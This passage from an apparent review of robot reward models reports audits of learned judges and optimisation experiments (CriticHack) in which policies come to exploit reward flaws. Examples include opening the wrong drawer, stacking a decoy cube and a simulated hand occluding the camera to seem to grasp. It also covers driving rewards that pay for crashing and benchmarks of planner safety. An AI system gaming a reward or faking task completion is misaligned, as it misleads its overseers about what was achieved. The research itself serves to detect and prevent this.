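The three models were right 72 to 77 per cent of the time on picking up and placing objects. Accuracy fell to the low or middle 60s for turning objects to a new position and for pouring, and to between 52 and 62 per cent for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. The tool-use figures are the least certain, because only 47 tasks involved tools, compared with 427 for picking and placing. Adding up scores may also have favoured slow runs, since a longer video has more scores to add. Even so, a drop to near chance is a serious weakness in a model meant to replace a human evaluator.

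In the run where the lid hit the bowl, all three models' scores kept rising during the collision. In another run, a robot spilled some nuts outside the plate while pouring them from a cup, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND continued to rise. In both videos the robot was getting closer to finishing the task, and the models seem to have rewarded that progress without penalising the collision or the spill.

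### What real failures add

Tian and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to a shortage of failures in the training data. To test this without retraining a model, they added examples of failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of failures, such as a robot grasping the right object but never releasing it, made little difference. Videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where mistakes are easy to see.

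For pouring and tool use, the judge also needed example scores for each moment of a failed run. Nobody had labelled the runs in that detail, so the researchers had GVL score the same pair of runs ten times and kept a set of scores that put the two runs in the same order as the human evaluator had. With these examples, accuracy on the hardest tasks rose by about 10 per cent. In one run, the judge now lowered its score sharply when the robot dropped a wiper.

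The descriptions and videos came from the same tasks on which the researchers tested the judge. A robot given a new job would have no such collection of earlier mistakes, so the gain could be smaller. The experiment shows that GPT-5 could recognise some failures it had been missing, once it had seen examples of them.

Tian and colleagues point out that the human evaluators could judge the runs without feeling the forces, in reply to the objection that cameras miss the information that matters, such as force and touch. Engineers cannot measure how often a reward model that has seen only successes would approve a failure, which is a problem for the proposal to have models report their uncertainty instead of collecting more failures.

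Manufactured failures can partly substitute for real ones. Liang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward models that each way of manufacturing failures teaches a model something different. A reversed video teaches it to lower its score when a robot retraces its path, but doesn't show what happens when a robot drops a peach. Changing the instruction teaches it to detect the wrong task, but may not teach it to detect a peach placed beside the plate, where the instruction is right and one detail of the scene is wrong.

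RoboMIND, a public dataset, includes about 5,000 natural failures by robots under human control, each labelled with its cause. Tian and colleagues want laboratories and companies to release the failures that already occur during testing and routine use. This seems more practical than causing accidents on purpose, although the rarest and most dangerous failures would still be missing.

### Why agreement with frame order is a weak test

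Many papers evaluate a reward model by its value-order correlation, which measures how consistently it gives higher scores to later frames in videos of successful runs. A correlation of 1 means the order of the scores perfectly matches the order of the frames. Time and progress increase together in a successful run, so a model can do well on this test even if it only recognises how late in the video a frame is.

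*ROBOMETER* contains a direct demonstration. The researchers trained one version on progress alone, then added comparisons, then added failed runs. They tested each version on 976 new videos from three institutions. Besides agreement with frame order, they measured how well the final scores ranked runs of different quality, using Kendall's coefficient:

(pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

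| Training | Agreement with frame order | Ranking of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress, comparisons and failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Agreement with frame order hardly changed, while the ranking score rose from 0.31 to 0.64. If there were no ties, this would mean that the share of pairs in the right order rose from about 66 to 82 per cent. From the first column alone, comparisons and failures would seem hardly worth collecting.

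### Four ways to look finished

RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark that Liang and colleagues published with their survey, concentrates on cases where progress and appearance differ. Its 1,117 videos show five kinds of robot attempting 52 tasks under the control of learned policies, so the failures arose naturally. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed or undone, and a program turned these marks into a reference score that falls when the robot loses something it had achieved. The benchmark groups its difficult cases into four suites:

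- **Motion without effect.** The robot moves as if it were doing the task, but nothing changes. It might wipe the table with an empty gripper or press a switch that doesn't flip.
- **Broken constraint.** The robot handles an object competently but chooses the wrong object, place or order.
- **Lost achievement.** The robot completes part of the task and later undoes it.
- **Missing view.** The camera does not show what decides whether the task is complete.

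The 27 evaluators included specialised models such as RoboReward and Robometer, and general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives results for six of them using a single camera, and for a control that only counts elapsed time. A "fall" is a moment when the reference score went down.

| Evaluator | Agreement with frame order | Ranking of final scores | Falls detected | Reported falls that were real |
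|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | None reported |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.46 | 0.42 | 51% | 15% |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.70 | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |

The best final scores were good enough for choosing between whole runs. With GPT-6.1 Sol, Flora-Rewarder or Jev 1.14 (a model that chooses among fixed answers), the run with the highest final score was the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. Final scores were also useful for filtering data, since the tenth of runs that Robometer, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest contained about twice as many full successes as a random tenth.

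Scores during a run were much less reliable. RoboReward missed 96 per cent of the falls, mostly because its five levels are too coarse to register small changes. RynnValue detected half of the falls, but about 85 per cent of its detections were false. In runs that suffered a setback or ended incomplete, the scores from nearly two thirds of the evaluators followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

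These results are compatible because the two uses need different information. To choose between finished runs, a model only has to compare outcomes, which the last images often show, but following a run requires it to detect when something goes wrong. Nine out of ten changes in the reference score were increases, so a model that always predicts progress is usually right. Training on frame number divided by video length also encourages models to always predict progress.

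General-purpose models also responded much more often to dropped objects than to misplaced ones. A misplaced object looks like success unless the model checks its position against the instruction. Robometer did better on wrong placements, though no specialised model detected more than half of the resulting falls. In one run, a robot putting books back knocked over the whole shelf. Five of the nine models plotted lowered their scores, while two ended with higher scores than before the accident.

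Hiding the decisive camera view made nearly every evaluator less accurate. When a camera showed nothing relevant, most models that compared two images at a time still reported progress. Models that received the whole video usually kept their scores constant. This is sensible, but the benchmark counts it as an error because the hidden task was changing. Extra cameras helped the models that took each view as a separate input, but not Flora-Rewarder, which received all the views tiled in one picture.

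The wording and format of the question can matter as much as the choice of model. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a ranking coefficient of 0.60 when given the frames in order and 0.27 when given them through GVL's shuffled method. Part of GVL's poor result in Tian and colleagues' audit may therefore come from the shuffling rather than from GPT-5. In RRM-Bench-1K, four of the seven general-purpose models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, ranked finished runs better than any specialised model did, so Tian and colleagues' accuracy figures probably understate what is now possible.

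### Where RoboValue agrees and where it clashes

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, tested many of the same models on 2,792 runs of 35 two-armed tasks, some simulated and some real. Their tests separate progress from elapsed time more directly. In one test, the model scores a single video that shows a successful run forwards and then backwards. The score should rise and then fall, but a model that relies on elapsed time would keep raising it.

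Another test uses a video of a robot that makes a mistake, then tries and fails to correct it. If the robot drops a peach, reaches for it and misses, the reward model's score should fall at the drop, rise during the attempt and fall again once the attempt has clearly failed. A third test keeps the video the same but changes one detail of the instruction, such as the object or where it should go.

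The results agree with the main finding of RRM-Bench-1K that models that scored well on forward progress often responded poorly to setbacks. Among models given no example of the task, Flora-Rewarder and GPT-6.1 Sol came first and second overall, and both had ranked finished runs well in RRM-Bench-1K. Flora-Rewarder scored 81.4 for tracking progress but only 15.6 for judging failures and recoveries, and 15.6 was the highest score any of these models achieved in that category.

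RoboReward performed very differently on the two benchmarks. It was among the better filters of finished runs in RRM-Bench-1K, but the 8-billion-parameter version came near the bottom in RoboValue, with an overall score of 1.8 compared with 53.0 for Flora-Rewarder. The scoring rules may explain part of this. RoboValue counts a tie between a successful run and a failed one as a mistake, and a model with only five score levels produces many ties. RoboValue also gives a lot of weight to changes within a run, which RoboReward was not built to score. The difference could also lie in the models themselves, because RRM-Bench-1K tested the smaller version. For an engineer choosing a model, the test closest to the intended use is a better guide than a single overall ranking.

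### When the judge reports a sub-task as done

A planner that works step by step relies on a test of whether each step is complete, and these audits suggest that wrongly marking a step as done is a likely error. For example, the robot might move a cloth over the plate without touching it. Because the motion looks right, the judge classifies the plate as clean, and the planner goes on to place the peach on a plate that is still dirty. A plan-level reward would give this plan the highest score, because the written plan has no errors.

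Small error rates add up over a plan. If each of six steps failed 10 per cent of the time and the judge approved a third of those failures, about 18 per cent of plans would contain at least one undetected failure. These rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that failures are independent. In practice, wrongly marking a step "done" makes later failures more likely, because the planner's history then contains an error.

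*ROBOMETER* describes a system in which a vision-language model divides a task into stages and Robometer's completion output determines when the robot moves to the next one. When the researchers used RoboReward for the same purpose during robot training, it often gave the top score after the robot had picked up the wrong object, so the attempt ended too early.

A stricter threshold would reduce false approvals, but it would also make the robot repeat steps it had already completed. The threshold should depend on the step, because repeating a pour could cause a spill, while repeating a wipe only wastes a few seconds. The judge also has to assess the sub-task the planner specified rather than the whole task. In RRM-Bench-1K, some videos showed a finished sub-task within an unfinished task. General-purpose models that received the whole video usually, and correctly, gave more credit when the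 instruction covered only the sub-task than when it covered the whole task. VLAC-Cut, SOLE-R1 and the Robo-Dopamine models did so less than half the time.

A more specific check may help. Thea, a system in Liang and colleagues' survey, compares the current image with a written condition for the step and returns "process", "success" or "failure" with its evidence. For the peach task, the condition would be that the plate has no visible stains, which is harder to satisfy with a convincing motion. The check still requires a camera that shows the plate. If none does, a fourth answer, "insufficient evidence", would be useful.

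None of these audits tests a plan-level reward. Two narrower checks provide the closest evidence. Human reviewers mostly agreed with the language model that filtered SafeBranch's pairs, but EMBGuard did little better than chance on real photographs. Liang and colleagues also list Guardian, a model trained to detect errors in planning as well as execution, but left it out of their benchmark. An audit of plan-level rewards would need people to rank written plans for the same scene, including pairs that differ by one missing precaution. It should be cheaper than the video audits because no robot would have to move.

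## Tests of what happens when a machine is optimised against an imperfect reward

An audit checks the reward model on a fixed set of runs, but training changes which runs the machine produces. Runs that score high become more common, including those the reward model scores too high. A mistake that affects one run in fifty barely lowers the accuracy measured in an audit, but after training it may affect most runs.

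A reward model can also learn errors from the people whose judgments train it. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots with a reward model learned from people's choices between short video clips. In a task that involved grasping an object, the simulated hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. People judged the clips from the same camera view, so their choices rewarded this behaviour. The researchers then added thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

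### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of damage with two of the audited reward models, Robometer and RoboReward. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The arm's policy turns camera images into short motions and doesn't write sub-task plans.

A run succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed run counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. After training by imitation alone, the policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. Most of the remaining runs achieved little.

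Each reward-training run then used 5,040 attempts. For comparison, the researchers repeated the training with the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points, measured on 512 test runs per policy.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
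| RoboReward-8B's score | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |

The small rise under the simulator's signal could be due to chance, but the rises under the learned rewards are much harder to explain that way. With three extra training runs for each of the first two rewards, wrong-drawer failures rose by 7 to 14 points in all eight Robometer runs and by at most about 4 points in the eight runs with the simulator's signal.

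The recipe in the last row combines predicted progress with a test that ends the attempt once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related experiment, the same test accepted 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures but only 73 per cent of real successes.

The researchers also ran the trained policies on a physical arm, with no further training and 120 trials per condition. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 per cent before reward training to 24.2 per cent with Robometer, but only to 10.0 per cent with the simulator's signal. Success rose from 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent with Robometer and 20.0 per cent with the simulator's signal. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards is about 4 to 25 points, so the effect probably carries over to real hardware, but its size is uncertain.

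### Why the wrong drawer pays

Robometer barely separated successes from wrong-drawer failures, even though it passed the two tests engineers tend to rely on when deciding whether to trust a reward model. It separated successes from failures overall, and the success rate rose during training. On the runs from before reward training, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. But a success outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

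The overall figure hides this weakness because only 72 of the 424 failures, or 17 per cent, involved the wrong drawer. Successes outscored the other failures 91 per cent of the time, and the overall figure is the weighted average:

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

A robot that opens the wrong drawer reaches, grips and pulls much as it should, so the video looks like progress. Robometer gave these runs an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successful runs and 0.32 for all runs. The other failures therefore averaged about 0.18.

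The formula for training with a KL penalty shows what follows from these scores. It multiplies the probability of each run by exp(r/β) and rescales. While the penalty is strong, meaning that 1/β is close to zero, the share of any type of outcome changes as follows:

d log(share) / d(1/β) = average reward of that outcome − average reward of all runs

Anything that scores above the overall average therefore becomes more common. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored about 0.3 above it, so training turned some low-scoring failures into successes and others into wrong-drawer failures. Successes scored slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, but that wasn't enough to prevent this. In a second set of experiments, which started from a different policy, Luo and colleagues compared runs from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the runs that had failed in other ways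 before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

Under stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In the second set of almost 21,000 runs, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring runs opened the wrong drawer. Best-of-N selection with a large N would presumably fail here too.

Robometer seems to recognise the kind of task but not which object the instruction names. Rescoring the videos with the instruction "pick up the cup" lowered the scores to about 0.01. When the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that had opened the middle one.

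### A prediction made before training

If this explanation is right, it should predict where training will go wrong. Luo and colleagues tested it on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the wrong cube replaced a correct stack rather than a low-scoring failure. The prediction therefore depended on whether the correct or the wrong stack scored higher.

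Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from the lower of the two positions, regardless of which cube it was. When a nearly red decoy was in that position, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average score of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The researchers therefore predicted that training would increase the share of wrong stacks, and it rose from 20 to 69 per cent.

The researchers predicted no such increase when they swapped the two cubes, or when they kept the red cube in the upper position but trained with both nearly red and blue decoys. Wrong stacks fell to zero in both cases, and success rose to 88 per cent in the first and 84 per cent in the second. The same reward model produced a good stacker or a very bad one depending on where the cubes stood, and an audit that averaged over the layouts could easily miss the difference.

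The comparison can also serve as a check before training. Engineers run the initial policy 120 to 512 times, label each outcome, score the runs and see whether a harmful outcome scores higher on average than the runs it would replace. The check was correct in all nine studies of full policy training, and in seven of them the researchers had made the prediction beforehand.

The result is promising, but it comes from one team and two tasks. Someone also has to anticipate the harmful outcome, because a run that breaks a vase would otherwise be counted only as one of the "other failures".

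### What published driving rewards would accept

Hand-written rewards can pay for the wrong behaviour too, and engineers can often calculate this without training anything. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 that used reinforcement learning for driving. The surveyed rewards are now history, but the tests are still useful. Their eight sanity checks look for:

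- payments for a way of driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, instead of for results
- rankings of two drives that nearly everyone would reverse
- more tolerance of risk than people would accept
- loopholes that trained vehicles exploit
- missing outcomes, such as passenger comfort
- outcomes that the reward counts twice
- tuning of the reward until one particular learning method behaves well
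- incomplete published descriptions of the reward and task

Failing any of the first four tests shows a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the others is a warning. In at least 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function rewarded a particular way of driving. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a vehicle from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

For nine papers, the researchers could estimate the total reward for a vehicle that arrives, one that crashes halfway and one that stays parked. In seven of the nine, the total was higher for crashing than for staying parked, usually because the reward increased with distance or speed and the penalty for a collision was small.

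For the other two, the researchers calculated an indifference point, the success rate p at which driving and staying parked earn the same on average:

reward for staying parked = p × reward for arriving + (1 − p) × reward for crashing

One of these rewards, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, was for crossing a junction. It gave 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every time step of 0.2 seconds. A crossing of about 20 metres took roughly four seconds, or 20 time steps.

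| Drive | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |
| Waits out the 20-second limit | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |

Solving for p gives 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. Driving earns more than waiting if the vehicle crashes in fewer than about one in six crossings. At that rate, the vehicle completes about five crossings and half of another for each crash, or one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

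The more cautious of the two rewards had an indifference point of about one collision per kilometre, still roughly 2,000 times the rate Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

Raising the collision penalty from 10 to about 90,000 would give the junction reward an indifference point of 1,000 kilometres per collision. The usual objection is that a policy that crashes often early in training would then learn never to move, and this can happen. *DriveMind* (2025) describes two methods whose only reward was a collision penalty, and both led to vehicles that stood still or nearly so. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its proper value.

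Later rewards do more to penalise danger before a crash. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties for tailgating, jerky control and a short time to collision. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds a risk term based on the positions and movements of nearby vehicles. In *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a verification program checks whether other rewards could ever make up for an unsafe event.

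Collision penalties have not always grown, however. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) awards 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If these were the only terms and staying parked scored zero, driving would score higher on average than staying parked even if the vehicle hit another one in 70 per cent of trips. A reward like this needs some other safeguard. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still described reward design as a neglected part of driving research.

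The same calculation applies to PDMS, on which a planner scores 0.583 for standing still while the reference planner drives on. A planner that never moved would have the same average score as one that drove perfectly in 58.3 per cent of scenes and crashed into other vehicles in the rest.

### Remedies and their evidence

The most successful remedy in CriticHack keeps the reward model, Robometer, unchanged and alters the images it scores. After each simulated run, a program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and renders the images again for Robometer to score. If the robot opened the wrong drawer, it appears to pull at nothing in the new images, so the score is low.

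Training on these scores raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. Training on the simulator's own signal gave about the same results. In the stacking layout that had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and wrong stacks disappeared. On the physical arm, the retrained policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for the original Robometer policies.

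The method needs a simulator during training. It would also hide some real damage, since a vase the robot had knocked over would be standing again in the new images. A designer would have to penalise such damage separately, based on what happened in the original run.

Separate safety constraints worked well in SafeVLA, but they depend on sensible limits. Luo and colleagues withheld the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than one millimetre. The initial policy had nudged another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes. Training under this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. A limit of 20 millimetres might have worked better, but they did not test it.

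Limiting the optimisation reduces both the harm and the benefit. In the second set of drawer experiments, wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7 points and success by 1.1 points after 10 rounds of training. The increases were 2.0 and 3.1 points after 20 rounds, and 3.8 and 8.4 points after 40. Stopping early may prevent the worst results, but wrong-drawer failures had risen along with success at every stopping point.

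Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Robometer and RoboReward both scored wrong-drawer failures almost as high as successes, so averaging the two would probably change little. The researchers instead multiplied Robometer's score by that of a small classifier trained on 384 runs with correct outcome labels. Success then rose by 15.5 points rather than 8.4, and wrong-drawer failures no longer increased. But the classifier did just as well alone, so the improvement came from the labels rather than from having a second judge.

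The evidence on real failures in training data is still indirect. Tian and colleagues improved a judge's rankings by including failures in its prompt, but they did not train a reward model on failures or optimise a robot against the improved judge. They expect the most informative failures to be those in which the robot still appears to make progress, and opening the wrong drawer fits that description.

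The type of failure probably matters more than the number. RoboReward gave both drawers nearly the same score, even though it had trained on videos with mismatched instructions. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. The proposal is sensible, but nobody has yet shown that it prevents the problem during training.

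Tian and colleagues also suggest that written rules and learned rewards could complement each other. For the drawer, a rule could check which drawer moved while a learned model judged how well the robot handled it.

People can review the initial policy's runs before training by watching a few hundred videos. Labelling all 5,040 attempts in every training run would remove most of the reason for having a reward model. The reviewers need a camera view that shows the outcome, or they may make the same mistake as the people who judged the simulated hand. Reviewing a sample again after training is useful because a policy can learn behaviour it never showed at the start.

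### From motions to sub-task plans

None of these systems wrote sub-task plans, and there seems to be no comparable experiment with a planner that does. The closest is another CriticHack test, which kept the robot policy fixed and trained a small selector to choose among 24 noise patterns, each of which made the robot move differently. The number of options is similar to the eighteen skills in IS-Bench.

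Having few options did not prevent the problem. In two GRPO runs with Robometer's reward, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Good options were available, since training on the simulator's signal produced 54 and 58 successes. With few options, training can concentrate almost entirely on whichever one scores highest. Across both tasks and two reward models, 11 of 20 such runs increased wrong-object failures.

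The mechanism is the same whether the machine produces motions or words. Suppose a weak planner does nothing in 60 per cent of attempts at the peach task, writes the unsafe plan A in 25 per cent and writes the safe plan B in 15 per cent. The scorer misses A's violations, so it gives A 0.80 and B 0.70, while doing nothing scores 0. These shares are illustrative, and the table shows how they change as the KL penalty weakens.

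| Penalty β | Does nothing | Plan A (unsafe) | Plan B (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 24.5% | 50.6% | 24.9% |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 81.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

At β = 0.5, safe plans have become much more common, but unsafe plans have doubled, so counting only the safe plans would be misleading. As the penalty weakens further, safe plans decline and eventually almost disappear.

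Written plans have the clear advantage that people and programs can read them. If the instruction names the middle drawer and the plan says "open the upper drawer", a short program can catch the mismatch by comparing the names. Robometer gave nearly full credit to a video of the same mistake, so a designer who trains a planner on video scores should add this kind of check, which requires almost no resources.

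Reading a plan helps less when the reviewer doesn't know enough about the scene, as with the dirty plate in plan A. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and might hide things in the wrong cabinets. A plan to open a cabinet, put a toy inside and close the door looks fine to a reviewer who doesn't know where the toy belongs.

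A correct plan can also receive a high reward when the robot executes it badly. The planner may write "open the middle drawer" and the skill may then open the upper one. If the video score is still high, training makes that plan more likely even though the robot opened the wrong drawer. Training could even favour steps whose failures look like successes, and nobody would see this by reading the plans.

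Before training, engineers could also apply the check to a plan-level reward. They would sample several hundred plans, label them and compare the average score of each kind of unsafe plan with the scores of the plans it would replace. Many of the plans would be identical, so people would need to read only the distinct ones for each scene.

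## Observation of released planners and vehicles in service

Researchers who train a planner know which reward they used and can test the planner before and after training. Outsiders can test only the finished version of a commercial language model or robotaxi. They can measure how safely it plans or drives, but they depend on the company for any information about the reward used to train it.

### A knife, a table and a child

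Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested 23 language models on DESPITE, a set of 12,279 planning tasks. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. The robot can reach the goal by putting the knife on the table or by shutting it in a drawer, but the drawer also keeps it away from the child.

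Each task is a PDDL problem. The model receives the available actions and the facts, such as a child being near the table, but not the rule that makes it dangerous to leave a knife there. A program steps through the plan and adds to a danger count whenever an action is harmful under the current conditions. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with a count of zero. No language model judges the plans, so the same plan always gets the same verdict.

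The tasks come from household planning benchmarks, a database of social norms and American hospital records of injuries, so the dangers include breaches of privacy and interruptions to a church service as well as burns and collisions. A language model wrote 33,728 candidate tasks. Automatic checks removed 46 per cent of them, and human reviewers rejected about a third of the rest. Some of the remaining labels are debatable, and many people would reverse those in one task about wiping a television. Pouring cleaner onto a rag counts as dangerous because the rag may drip, while spraying the screen directly counts as safe.

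The main results cover 1,044 tasks that had proved difficult for a panel of seven models. Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4 per cent of them, but its plans for about 28 per cent were dangerous.

The researchers also measured "safety intention", the share of plans that avoid danger whether or not they work, to separate safety awareness from planning ability. The program changes the state so that every action becomes possible, skips actions that don't exist and checks whether any danger follows. Among 18 open models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, the share of working plans ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 per cent, while safety intention ranged from 38 to 57 per cent. The share of working plans rose by about 27 percentage points, and safety intention by 4.5, for each tenfold increase in model size.

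Zhang, Qu and colleagues found that the share of safe, working plans is close to

share of working plans × safety intention

The formula gives 56.5 per cent for the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and the measured figure was 56.3. It is less accurate for weaker planners. For Llama-3.1-405B, it gives 27 per cent, compared with a measured 22.

Llama-3.1-405B avoided danger in 41 per cent of the plans that worked, and the published rates imply that it did so in about 64 per cent of those that didn't. A plan that leaves out necessary steps has fewer chances to cause harm, so safety intention probably overstates how safe weak planners are. Safety awareness may therefore improve with size somewhat more than the nearly flat trend suggests. But good planning clearly doesn't guarantee it. Among the five models that completed over 90 per cent of the tasks, the share of working plans that were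 also safe ranged from 48 to 81 per cent.

Models were more likely to miss a danger when avoiding it took extra steps, and when it involved a social norm rather than a physical hazard. Irrelevant actions also made their plans less safe. When the researchers added between 2 and 64 such actions to the descriptions of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini still produced working plans almost every time, but its rate of safe plans fell by 23 percentage points. A robot in a real kitchen can take many irrelevant actions, so the main results may overstate how safely the models plan.

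### Similar training on paper

The researchers compared safety intention with what each developer had disclosed about training its model to behave well. The table gives some of their results.

| Model | Disclosed training | Safety intention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, highest reasoning effort | Reinforcement learning with safety rewards | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Imitation, then reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback | 73.7% |
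| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking | GRPO and several stages of reinforcement learning | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Imitation, filtering of samples, DPO | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | Reinforcement learning with safety rewards | 54.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback | 50.3% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 have the same entry for training, but their results differ by 27 points. GPT-5 reasoned at length before answering, whereas GPT-5.1 answered without reasoning. That setting alone can change the result substantially, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose safety intention was 46 per cent without thinking and 57 per cent with it. The 27-point difference therefore does not show that safety rewards have no effect on planning, or that OpenAI's worked once and then failed.

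The models also differ in size, training data and much else that their developers keep private. "Reinforcement learning with safety rewards" could describe many different rewards, and none of the developers documented any training aimed at the safety of robot plans. To measure a reward's effect, researchers would need to compare two versions of one model that differ only in that reward, run with the same settings. The tests of driving planners before and after reward training came close to this. DESPITE can show that GPT-5 planned more safely than GPT-5.1 under these conditions, but it cannot explain why.

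### Noticing a hazard and dealing with it

A model may identify a hazard but not plan a step to remove it. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six kinds of hazard in simulated kitchens, such as a phone lying in a sink where the robot is about to wash a knife. In one test, a model had to report any hazard in the scene. In the other, the same model acted as the planner and had to choose the next step, which should have been to remove the hazard.

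When the models received a written description of the visible objects along with the image, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 92.5 per cent of the hazards but dealt with only 60.1 per cent. The researchers tested it on 100 examples because of the cost. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, recognised 61 per cent and dealt with 12 per cent. Qwen3-VL-32B dealt with 20 per cent. It chose the expected action 81 per cent of the time when there was no hazard, so it could evidently plan, but it tended to carry on with the task despite a hazard.

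The scoring may explain part of the gap. To get credit for planning, a model had to choose the one accepted action and also label its purpose as removing a hazard. The models' ability to recognize hazards was easier to overstate, because nearly all of them reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had added none.

Torres-Fonseca and colleagues then had a second copy of the model judge the scene and pass its warning to the planner. This raised Qwen3-VL-32B's average from 20 to 33 per cent. For misuse of appliances, the figure rose from under 1 to 71 per cent, but for fire hazards it fell from 71 to 44. A judge can therefore help a planner overall and still make it worse at something it had been doing well. (SafeBranch's preference training also improved results on this benchmark.)

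*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) compares models' safety judgements of single actions with the whole plans they write. Nine models were first given descriptions of the surroundings and classified 1,000 actions as safe or unsafe. They then planned 243 household tasks in scenes with an average of 12 potential hazards, such as an expired potato, a metal plate near the microwave or a stove left on. A text-based simulator checked each plan during execution and at the end.

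Qwen3-32B identified 92 per cent of the unsafe actions, but only 28 to 51 per cent of its plans were free of hazards, depending on the prompt. Small error rates that add up over a plan could explain much of this gap, rather than a failure to apply the model's ability to identify unsafe actions when planning. A planner that avoided each hazard 92 per cent of the time would avoid all of 12 independent hazards in only about 37 per cent of plans.

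Errors in identifying unsafe actions can't explain all of the hazards in the plans. Gemini 3 Pro identified 99 per cent of unsafe actions, which by the same calculation would give about 91 per cent of plans without hazards. The actual figure was 37 per cent with a basic prompt. It reached 85 per cent only when the prompt included safety advice and examples and asked the model to review its plan. The model could recognise most of the hazards but needed prompting to check for them.

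### Safe examples and written guidelines

CAPSafe's prompts contained two worked examples. The basic version showed successful plans in harmless scenes. Another version added hazards to the same tasks and showed plans that avoided them. A third kept the harmless examples and added general safety guidelines, which GPT-5 wrote by summarizing the benchmark's hazards. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed safely.

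| Model | Basic | Safe examples | Guidelines | Both | Both, then self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.8 | 58.0 | 67.5 | 76.1 | 78.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9 | 48.6 | 44.9 | 53.5 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.1 | 44.4 | 43.2 | 53.1 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.0 | 39.5 | 18.5 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.6 | 30.9 | 16.9 | 31.3 | 30.6 |

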